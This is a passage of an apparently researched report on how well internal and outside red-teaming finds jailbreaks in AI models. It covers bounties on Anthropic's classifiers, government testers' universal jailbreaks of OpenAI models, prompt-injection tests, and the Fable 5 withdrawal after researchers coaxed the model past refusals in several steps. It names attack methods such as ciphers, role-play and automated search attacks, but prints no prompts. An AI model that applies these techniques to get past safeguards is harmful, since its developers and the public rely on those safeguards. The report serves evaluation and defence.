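| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Misleading context built up in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoded or disguised text | 139 | 9.4% |
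| Ready-made triggers from earlier research | 51 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

Ready-made triggers had the highest success rate but were not the most popular technique. With 12 successes in 51 conversations, that rate has a wide margin of error. The students came from one course and attacked one small model, and some of their nine tasks, such as getting it to reveal a hidden word, have little to do with crime. Their preferences are weak evidence about attackers in general, but they match the forum prompts even though the two groups worked under very different conditions.

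An internal team that tests role-play thoroughly will probably cover much of what casual users try. The thousands of rarer tactics in the chat logs are harder to cover, but many may exploit the same few weaknesses, which a team could find without trying every tactic. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Giarrusso and colleagues traced tactics to the underlying weaknesses, so their counts don't show how much a team would miss.

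### How attacks change

Test prompts also go out of date. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a ten-month dataset from 2023 and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own earlier judgements, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3% over the whole period.

This worked because most new jailbreaks were modest variations on old ones. The detector did much worse on two kinds of computer-generated attack absent from its training data, catching only 10% and 14% of those that had produced harmful answers. A second method, which ignored a prompt's style and tested whether the prompt could get a model to answer several kinds of harmful request, caught 51% and 79%.

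The drift in this dataset is partly simulated. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for prompts that worked. Piet and colleagues used the votes to estimate how often people would have used each prompt on a given day. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. Attackers who see their prompts blocked might change their methods faster.

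An internal red team has the same problem if it relies on a library of known jailbreaks, because the library resembles current attacks less each month. Regularly adding examples from forums and chat logs may be enough to keep up with gradual changes. But to test for a new kind of attack, the team has to invent it first or notice it soon after someone else does.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can draw test prompts from their own users' conversations, which outside researchers lack. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study from OpenAI, describes how the company replays past conversations using a new model and counts the failures in its replies. OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tool use.

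For GPT-5.4, the researchers made predictions before they saw the real results. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the replays got the direction of change right 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is the most direct evidence that prompts built to provoke failures can be a poor guide to how often those failures occur in use, though such prompts may still be good for finding failures.

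Outside groups can use the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. OpenAI checked predictions based on WildChat against its private data and found them surprisingly accurate, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The predictions were least accurate where use had changed most, especially for technical work and tasks that a model carries out by itself.

Replays are less suited to predicting attacks. OpenAI's study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, Codex (its coding tool), its API, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. An attacker who wanted to avoid attention might well be among those excluded. The messages in a replay are also already written, so the sender cannot change approach when the new model refuses.

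## What outside testers add before release

Before a release, developers often invite outsiders to attack a system that their own staff have already tested. The best-documented cases involve Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples that language models generate from a constitution, a written list of rules for what the classifiers should allow and block.

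### The bounty on the prototype

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty on a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including professors, experienced red teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The paper estimates from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate may be too high because the researchers calibrated it using participants' own reports of their hours.

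The participants tried to find one jailbreak that would get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer, and paid out $95,000 in all.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had more than five acceptable answers. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had helped it by letting the system send up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the error.

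The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty was for a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. The results give this objection some support. Four reports included answers to the hardest question and more than 30 included answers to the easiest, so someone with access to all the reports could have obtained an answer that met the required standard for every question.

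Many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest. In the most successful reports, participants often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to write answers so long that they matched many items on the grading list. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the safeguards. Prize money can therefore draw outside testers away from the failures that matter most, since a real attacker gains nothing by fooling a grader.

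### The public challenge

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a version whose refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page published with the paper, describes an automated test of this version with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. No single technique got the model to answer all ten of the test's questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

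In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system built with the revised method. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours making more than 300,000 attempts. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Four participants passed every level, all of them in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It judged another to be borderline because its finder had to supply parts of the last answer. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

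Outside participants in the challenge found a universal jailbreak within a week, although Anthropic's automated tests had shown no sign of one. Those tests combined known techniques in a fixed set of prompts, whereas the participants could keep adjusting their attacks.

The public found a universal jailbreak and the invited testers did not, but these two groups of outsiders are harder to compare with each other because almost everything else about their tests differed.

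| | Prototype bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours in two months | 3,700 hours in one week |
| Questions | 10, on several kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grading during the attack |
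| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to succeed |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

A system that refuses nearly half of ordinary requests leaves an attacker few ways to succeed. Automatic grading helped the public testers because, as Anthropic points out, a real attacker could judge an answer only by trying to follow its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them or investigated people who kept triggering them. The number of testers is also uncertain. All 339 people counted passed the first level, which suggests the count leaves out anyone who failed it.

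Chance could also explain the different results. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break, and attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average. In 4,720 hours, they would still find none about 28% of the time.

### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four later systems. Participants again tried to get a system to answer eight questions about weapons with a single jailbreak. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

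| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which refused only 0.05% of real traffic. CNAS describes this as the first time that testers found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's defences. They had also found none in the 2025 prototype, but it refused too many requests to be practical.

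Attackers found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the production version, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than the number of attempts suggests. They found four in 695,000 attempts on the first system in the table. If the production version had been equally vulnerable, there would still have been about a 32% chance of finding none. The bounty rules and questions also changed between systems, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

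A bounty can also miss universal jailbreaks. Participants didn't find any in the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The participants' 569,000 attempts were not enough, perhaps because few bounty hunters had those experts' skills or tools.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking in February 2026. Zhu, Wang and colleagues later ran it against the classifiers on three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, which the production version of the classifiers protects (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026). Of 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% got through. Anthropic may have changed the classifiers since January, but a bounty that finds no failures evidently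 gives little assurance about a method its participants did not use.

### Government testers and OpenAI's models

The institute also attacks OpenAI's models before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for that model. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the final repair because the version it received had a configuration problem. In OpenAI's other outside testing, the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified.

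OpenAI searched GPT-5.6 much more intensively, spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the attacker completed 10.0% of the tasks against the first version of the safeguards and none after repairs. Four private firms also tested the model for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

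The UK institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the July launch, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's internal search had therefore left failures that skilled outsiders could reach quickly. OpenAI does not report whether that search had already found any of the institute's jailbreaks, so the share of failures it caught is unknown. Cyber misuse did appear to be the weaker area in OpenAI's own testing. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

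The institute had access that a criminal would lack. For GPT-5.6, it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In separate tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI had also given it models without some of the usual guardrails and switched off certain protections so that it could test others. This access makes testers more likely to find failures, but the time they take is a poor estimate of how long a real attacker would need. A determined attacker without such access may still have weeks to keep trying.

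### Repairing one jailbreak or a whole class

The institute's warning about similar jailbreaks suggests that OpenAI had blocked particular attacks without removing the weakness behind them. Suppose a weakness allows 1,000 jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and testers need an average of five hours to find one. Removing the weakness would stop all 1,000. Blocking only the ten that testers report would leave 990, and finding the next one would take an average of about 5.05 hours.

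OpenAI's drop from 10.0% to 0% on CyberGym is for a single attack, so the repair may block only that attack or the whole class. To find out which, the developer can ask skilled testers to look for new attacks and see whether finding them takes much longer.

By that measure, OpenAI's safeguards did not clearly improve between April and July. The institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The institute's staff may have become faster with practice, which would make it hard to detect an improvement in the safeguards from the hours needed.

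OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to new training methods. If the tests contain kinds of attack that OpenAI did not use in training, Astra may have learned to resist whole classes of jailbreak. The number of hours the institute needed to break Astra would be better evidence of this.

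Anthropic has tried to fix a class of failures by redesigning its classifiers. In the first system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, one classifier read only the request and the other only the answer. Attackers got past it with answers that looked harmless without the request. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both, and high-risk vulnerabilities fell from about 19 to 9 per million attempts. But the second system had only two such vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about one time in five. The change is still a better repair than blocking individual attacks, because it removes a weakness that many attacks relied on.

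### People and automated attackers

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 gives results from prompt injection tests with both human and automated attackers. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

In a week-long bounty run by the security firm Gray Swan, expert red teamers attacked several models in 11 scenarios without knowing which model was which. They succeeded in 0.19% of attempts against both Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 1.41% against the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also ran Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks through search and trial and error and draws on human insights. Anthropic's own browser test used attacks written by professional red teamers. The table gives the share of attempts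 that succeeded against models with extended thinking and no extra safeguards.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, people in the bounty | 0.10% | 0.41% | 3.3% |
| Coding, Shade | 0.31% | 7.03% | 12.71% |
| Computer use, people in the bounty | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.45% |
| Computer use, Shade | 2.25% | 7.14% | 12.0% |
| Browser use, Anthropic's internal test | 0.93% | 31.5% | 50.7% |

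Shade's higher success rates do not mean that it attacks better than the people in the bounty. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, and their failed early attempts lowered their success rates. Shade had optimised its attacks before the count began, and it made 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan had also trained Shade for the coding test on a set of models that included Sonnet 4.6, which makes that model look worse.

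Sonnet 4.6 was the most vulnerable model in all five tests, but the comparison between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 varied. In coding, human attacks succeeded about four times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5, and Shade's attacks succeeded 23 times as often. In computer use, people did equally well against both models, while Shade succeeded about three times as often against Opus 4.8. In a third part of the bounty, where the models used other tools, no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.35% against Sonnet 5.

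From the internal results alone, a developer would have expected outsiders to find Opus 4.8 much easier to attack than Sonnet 5, but the outsiders' overall success rates were the same against both models. Automation cannot fully explain this, because people wrote the attacks in the browser test, which shows the largest gap. The choice of scenarios probably also matters, and the bounty had only three or four for each kind of task.

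An average success rate also doesn't show how unevenly failures are spread. Shade succeeded in 0.31% of its attempts against Sonnet 5 in coding. If every scenario had been equally difficult, 200 attempts at each would have produced at least one success in about 18 of the 40 scenarios. Shade succeeded in only seven, so a few scenarios were much easier than the rest. Outsiders who happened to try those scenarios would find Sonnet 5 far less secure than its average suggests.

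### How expert attacks differ from academic ones

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, the British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Most came from experienced red teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, whereas earlier studies of this kind had relied mainly on academic attacks.

Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 (68%) use a cipher to disguise the request and the answer. The students in Rome, who attacked one small model, used encoded or disguised text in only 10% of conversations and role-play five times as often. The two figures measure different things, and Zhu and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so 68% is not an estimate of how often experts use ciphers. It is still plausible that experts use them more than the students did, because role-play only affects whether the model itself answers, while a cipher also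 hides the text from a separate classifier. Ciphers were also among the most successful strategies in Anthropic's public challenge.

Academic researchers have also published cipher attacks, so the sources differ less in technique than in the defenses their attacks have to overcome. Many academic attacks need only persuade a model to answer, while bounty hunters and government testers also have to get past the classifiers around it, and some of their jailbreaks combine several methods. In the prototype bounty, Sharma and colleagues noticed that the successful reports did not include well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. An internal team that tests a system protected by classifiers mainly with published attacks may therefore get a reassuring result and still miss what a skilled outsider would try.

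Disguising a request can also make the model's answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An internal team might reasonably give low priority to a jailbreak that produces such poor answers.

Zhu and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as models improve. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score across the jailbreaks and five science tests, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Complex ciphers still reduced the models' ability by about a third, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced it by less than 5% in the three models with classifiers. A jailbreak that an internal team set aside because the answers were poor could therefore become useful to attackers when the developer releases a more capable model,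 even if the safeguards stay the same.

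## What outsiders found after the release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic described its safety tests in detail at release, so readers can compare what testers found beforehand with what outsiders found afterwards.

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers too good at hacking for general release. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a safety classifier modelled on the Constitutional Classifiers. If the safeguards block a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

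### The tests before release

The system card that Anthropic (2026) published with the model describes a bounty in two parts. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were simpler ones that could also serve defence. The private part used Fable 5 itself and drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

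The private result adds little evidence. If Fable 5 were exactly as easy to jailbreak as the public target, 2,000 attempts would still all fail about 96% of the time. Unlike real attackers, participants also could not automate their attacks heavily, because they had no API access, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

Anthropic also hired testing firms, which mostly attacked the modified Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs found a way to make the model exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version of the safeguards. The firm spent about five more days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, without finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs tried established techniques for about 20 hours and failed to obtain ransomware. ALICE could not get the model to complete any task, but found the safeguards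 inconsistent on requests that could help either attackers or defenders.

Another partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with single requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model complied with none. The UK institute, which could design its own attacks, found a jailbreak in a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several malicious steps of a longer task. They could not yet make it complete such tasks reliably, and they were still working when Anthropic released the model.

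Anthropic had expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but they lasted only hours for single questions. The institute cautioned that its testing time does not measure how robust the safeguards are, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

### The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak

Anthropic said on 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. The system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, while Anthropic's launch announcement requires it to let a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards. The institute's jailbreak worked on a range of single questions but only sometimes on longer tasks, so it probably meets neither definition and does not contradict Anthropic's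 statement.

The launch announcement was also more careful than the later statement of 12 June. It said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak for long tasks "so far", and that the institute had made progress towards one. The 12 June statement did not mention that experts had got answers to single questions within hours.

CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks separately on breadth (how many kinds of request they work on) and depth (whether they work in single replies, conversations or long tasks). By these measures, the institute had found a fairly broad but shallow jailbreak. Anthropic has a reason to care more about depth, since it thinks widespread abuse depends on long tasks, but a single answer about how to exploit a flaw can still help someone who does the rest of the work.

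As with Anthropic's earlier bounties, failing to find a universal jailbreak does not rule one out. If searchers found one every 330 hours on average, 1,000 hours of searching would still find none 5% of the time. At the same rate, a thousand people who each spent three hours on the model after release could expect to find about nine.

### Pliny's announcement

Shortly after the release, Pliny the Liberator, a hacker well known for jailbreaks, announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny used several AI agents together and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer.

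Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but had not disabled the separate classifiers. It said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

The second objection is plausible because Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests in Anthropic's apps, although the apps notify the user when this happens. The first objection depends on what counts as a failure. Fable 5's new classifiers cover a few subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A user who asks for help with psychological manipulation and gets past the model's own refusals may face few other safeguards. Anthropic has therefore defended its strongest safeguards better than it has answered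 the broader claim that Fable 5 would say things it was trained to refuse.

### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, also tested the new model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers found a way past its safeguards to information that could help a cyberattack, and that Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

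The next day, the government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. That evening, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without its approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). If they had found the same jailbreak independently, several groups would have found the same failure within three days of release. CNAS writes that researchers at several companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, but gives no details. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, so the callers may have been passing on Amazon's news.

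Much of the public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review it. According to CyberScoop, Moussouris said the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first but complied when the researchers approached the task in several steps. Anthropic says the model found a number of flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

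### Whether the Amazon finding was a failure

Anthropic's main defence is that the researchers got nothing they couldn't have got from other models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She did not consider this a jailbreak, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse at defence.

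Administration officials said the bypass gave access to dangerous abilities, but they published no technical evidence with the order. White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and been "overly confident".

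The disagreement is partly about whether a bypass has to be dangerous to count. Fable 5 refused the request and later did the work, so the researchers did get around a safeguard. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic meant that safeguard to hold. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. The list labels fixing simple or known flaws "benign" and finding flaws that other models can also find "low-risk dual use". Anthropic still blocks many requests of the second kind as part of its safety margin, but doesn't regard them as highly concerning.

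By this list, most of what the researchers obtained was not a serious failure, but the exploit demonstration is harder to classify. The list includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that the classifiers should block, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A demonstration could be covered even if a small model could also have written it. Anthropic published the list after the dispute, so it is weak evidence of what the company counted as a serious failure in June.

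The comparison with weaker models shows that these particular answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but not how much the technique could unlock. The researchers used code with known flaws, which Anthropic describes as minor and relatively simple, so even full access to the model's abilities might have produced similar answers. A better test would apply the technique to code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

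Comparing a model with its rivals also makes the result depend on how well other developers guard their models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. If attackers can already get that help elsewhere, a second model that provides it adds little to their abilities, but it is still doing something its developer meant to prevent.

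### Eleven jailbreaks from an old catalogue

0DIN, a business that pays researchers for jailbreaks, keeps a catalogue of known ones and tries them on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of these jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall says Pliny's jailbreak led to the withdrawal, but Anthropic, Axios and Fortune say Amazon's report did.

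The withdrawal cut 0DIN's test short, so Hall treats the 11 jailbreaks that worked as a minimum. If the untried jailbreaks were as likely to work as the ones 0DIN had tried, and 0DIN had covered half the catalogue, a full run would have found about 22. At the same success rate, the total would have reached the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 only if 0DIN had covered about 12% of the catalogue. Fable 5 was therefore probably much harder to break with known jailbreaks than earlier models, though the test is weaker evidence of how well it would resist new ones.

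Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, the subjects of the 11 jailbreaks or the quality of the answers. Some answers may have come from Opus 4.8 if 0DIN tested through an interface that switches models. 0DIN sells a tool for testing models against known jailbreaks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise them.

The 11 successes may be consistent with the partner's earlier test, in which none of 30 public jailbreaks worked. That partner asked only for help with cyberattacks, while 0DIN's count may include other subjects. Chance could also explain the difference. If the catalogue held 1,000 jailbreaks, a random sample of 30 would include none of the 11 about 70% of the time.

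### What Anthropic could have known

Based on the public record, these findings can only tentatively be sorted into failures that Anthropic missed, knew about but did not fix, fixed incompletely, or introduced after testing.

| Finding | Most likely explanation | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's jailbreak for single questions | Known at release and left in place | Whether any attacker also found it |
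| Pliny's answers | Known weakness left in place, if they count as failures | Which answers came from Fable 5 |
| Amazon's code reviews | Known weakness left in place, or missed technique | Whether internal testers had tried the technique |
| 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks | Missed or incompletely repaired | Whether Anthropic had received them earlier |

The institute's case is the clearest, because Anthropic described the jailbreak in its system card. Anthropic released the model anyway, relying on monitoring and further fixes to limit the damage. It also told SecurityWeek that coaxing a model past its refusals was a well-known limitation of nearly all language models, so it almost certainly knew about the general weakness that Pliny used.

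Whether testing before release had already found the failure Amazon reported depends on how similar two failures must be to count as the same. ALICE had already reported that borderline requests were blocked inconsistently, and both successful attacks in the public bounty were on tasks of that kind, so Anthropic had evidence of the broader weakness before release. But it has not published enough about its internal tests to show whether its own staff or programs had used the same technique as Amazon. Any of its automated attacker's few successes against Fable 5 might have been similar.

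0DIN's jailbreaks were old, so an internal team with the catalogue could have tried them before release. If Anthropic had received some of them and trained earlier models to resist them, their success on Fable 5 would suggest that the training hadn't fully worked. If 0DIN had kept them private, their success would count as a gap in the internal team's search.

None of these weaknesses clearly entered the product after testing, but some could have. Most outside testers attacked Opus 4.8, which had its own probe, so their results might not have shown a weakness in the probe trained for Fable 5. Pliny, Amazon and 0DIN had only a few days before the withdrawal, and none of their findings is a known attack by a criminal or a hostile state. These findings are too few, and too different from ordinary attacks, to calculate the internal team's recall.

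### The return on 1 July

The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The 99% figure does not cover reworded versions of the technique. Requests blocked in the apps go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. If Opus 4.8's safeguards allow the request, the user may get much the same answer. The repair would then matter mainly for flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

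Anthropic does not say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks. Before the change, more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 involved no switch to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users were already complaining that the model was too restrictive.

Moussouris had predicted that a repair would harm defenders, and in July she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". The high blocking rate counts against her view that nobody could fix the behaviour, but the extra refusals are the kind of harm she had warned about. Outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth it without a count of those refusals.

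### A scale for severity

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft its severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores to get a provisional level:

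- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. For example, they may raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign level 0.

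The outcome of the Amazon case would probably depend on this rule. The technique was apparently simple, and press coverage made it easier to find, so it could score highly for ease and discoverability. But if weaker models can do everything it unlocked, its capability gain is zero and the other scores don't matter. The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the technique unlocked, so they could use the same scale and still reach different results.

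A jailbreak's level can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before other tools could detect it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Anyone who compares failures found before and after a release should therefore rate both against the tools available on the same date.

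CNAS's proposed scale covers similar ground, but it adds depth and has no rule that ends the assessment early. It would have government bodies do the assessment, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves open who should make the final decision. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. It has also said that a team will watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

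### Later tests of Fable 5 and its successor

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Fable 5 on a much wider range of subjects than the bounty had covered. Franco applied automated attacks to 7,826 harmful requests. These included TAP, which searches through many versions of a prompt using the target's replies as a guide, and PAP, which rewords the request once to make it more persuasive. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

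| Attack and subject | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP, all subjects | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| PAP, all subjects | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP, cybersecurity | 7.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Fable 5 was very hard to break on cybersecurity but easier to break on other subjects. On misinformation, the two attacks together succeeded 21.7% of the time, more often than against either of the other models. This fits Anthropic's reply to Pliny, since an attacker could get the model to answer on some subjects without defeating the cyber classifiers. But the tests may have come after Anthropic strengthened those classifiers, so they are weaker evidence about the version that Pliny and Amazon attacked.

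Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP came from attempts it didn't answer. When Franco counted only attempts that drew a reply, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. A blocked request is still a success for the safeguards, but when Fable 5 did reply, it was apparently about as easy to manipulate as Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 overall, especially against persuasion. Franco used a different attacking model for the newer tests, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Anthropic had also changed what it wanted the safeguards to block. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the model allows vulnerability discovery, so much of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June, apart from the exploit demonstration, would no longer count as a failure.

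## What malicious users of AI systems do

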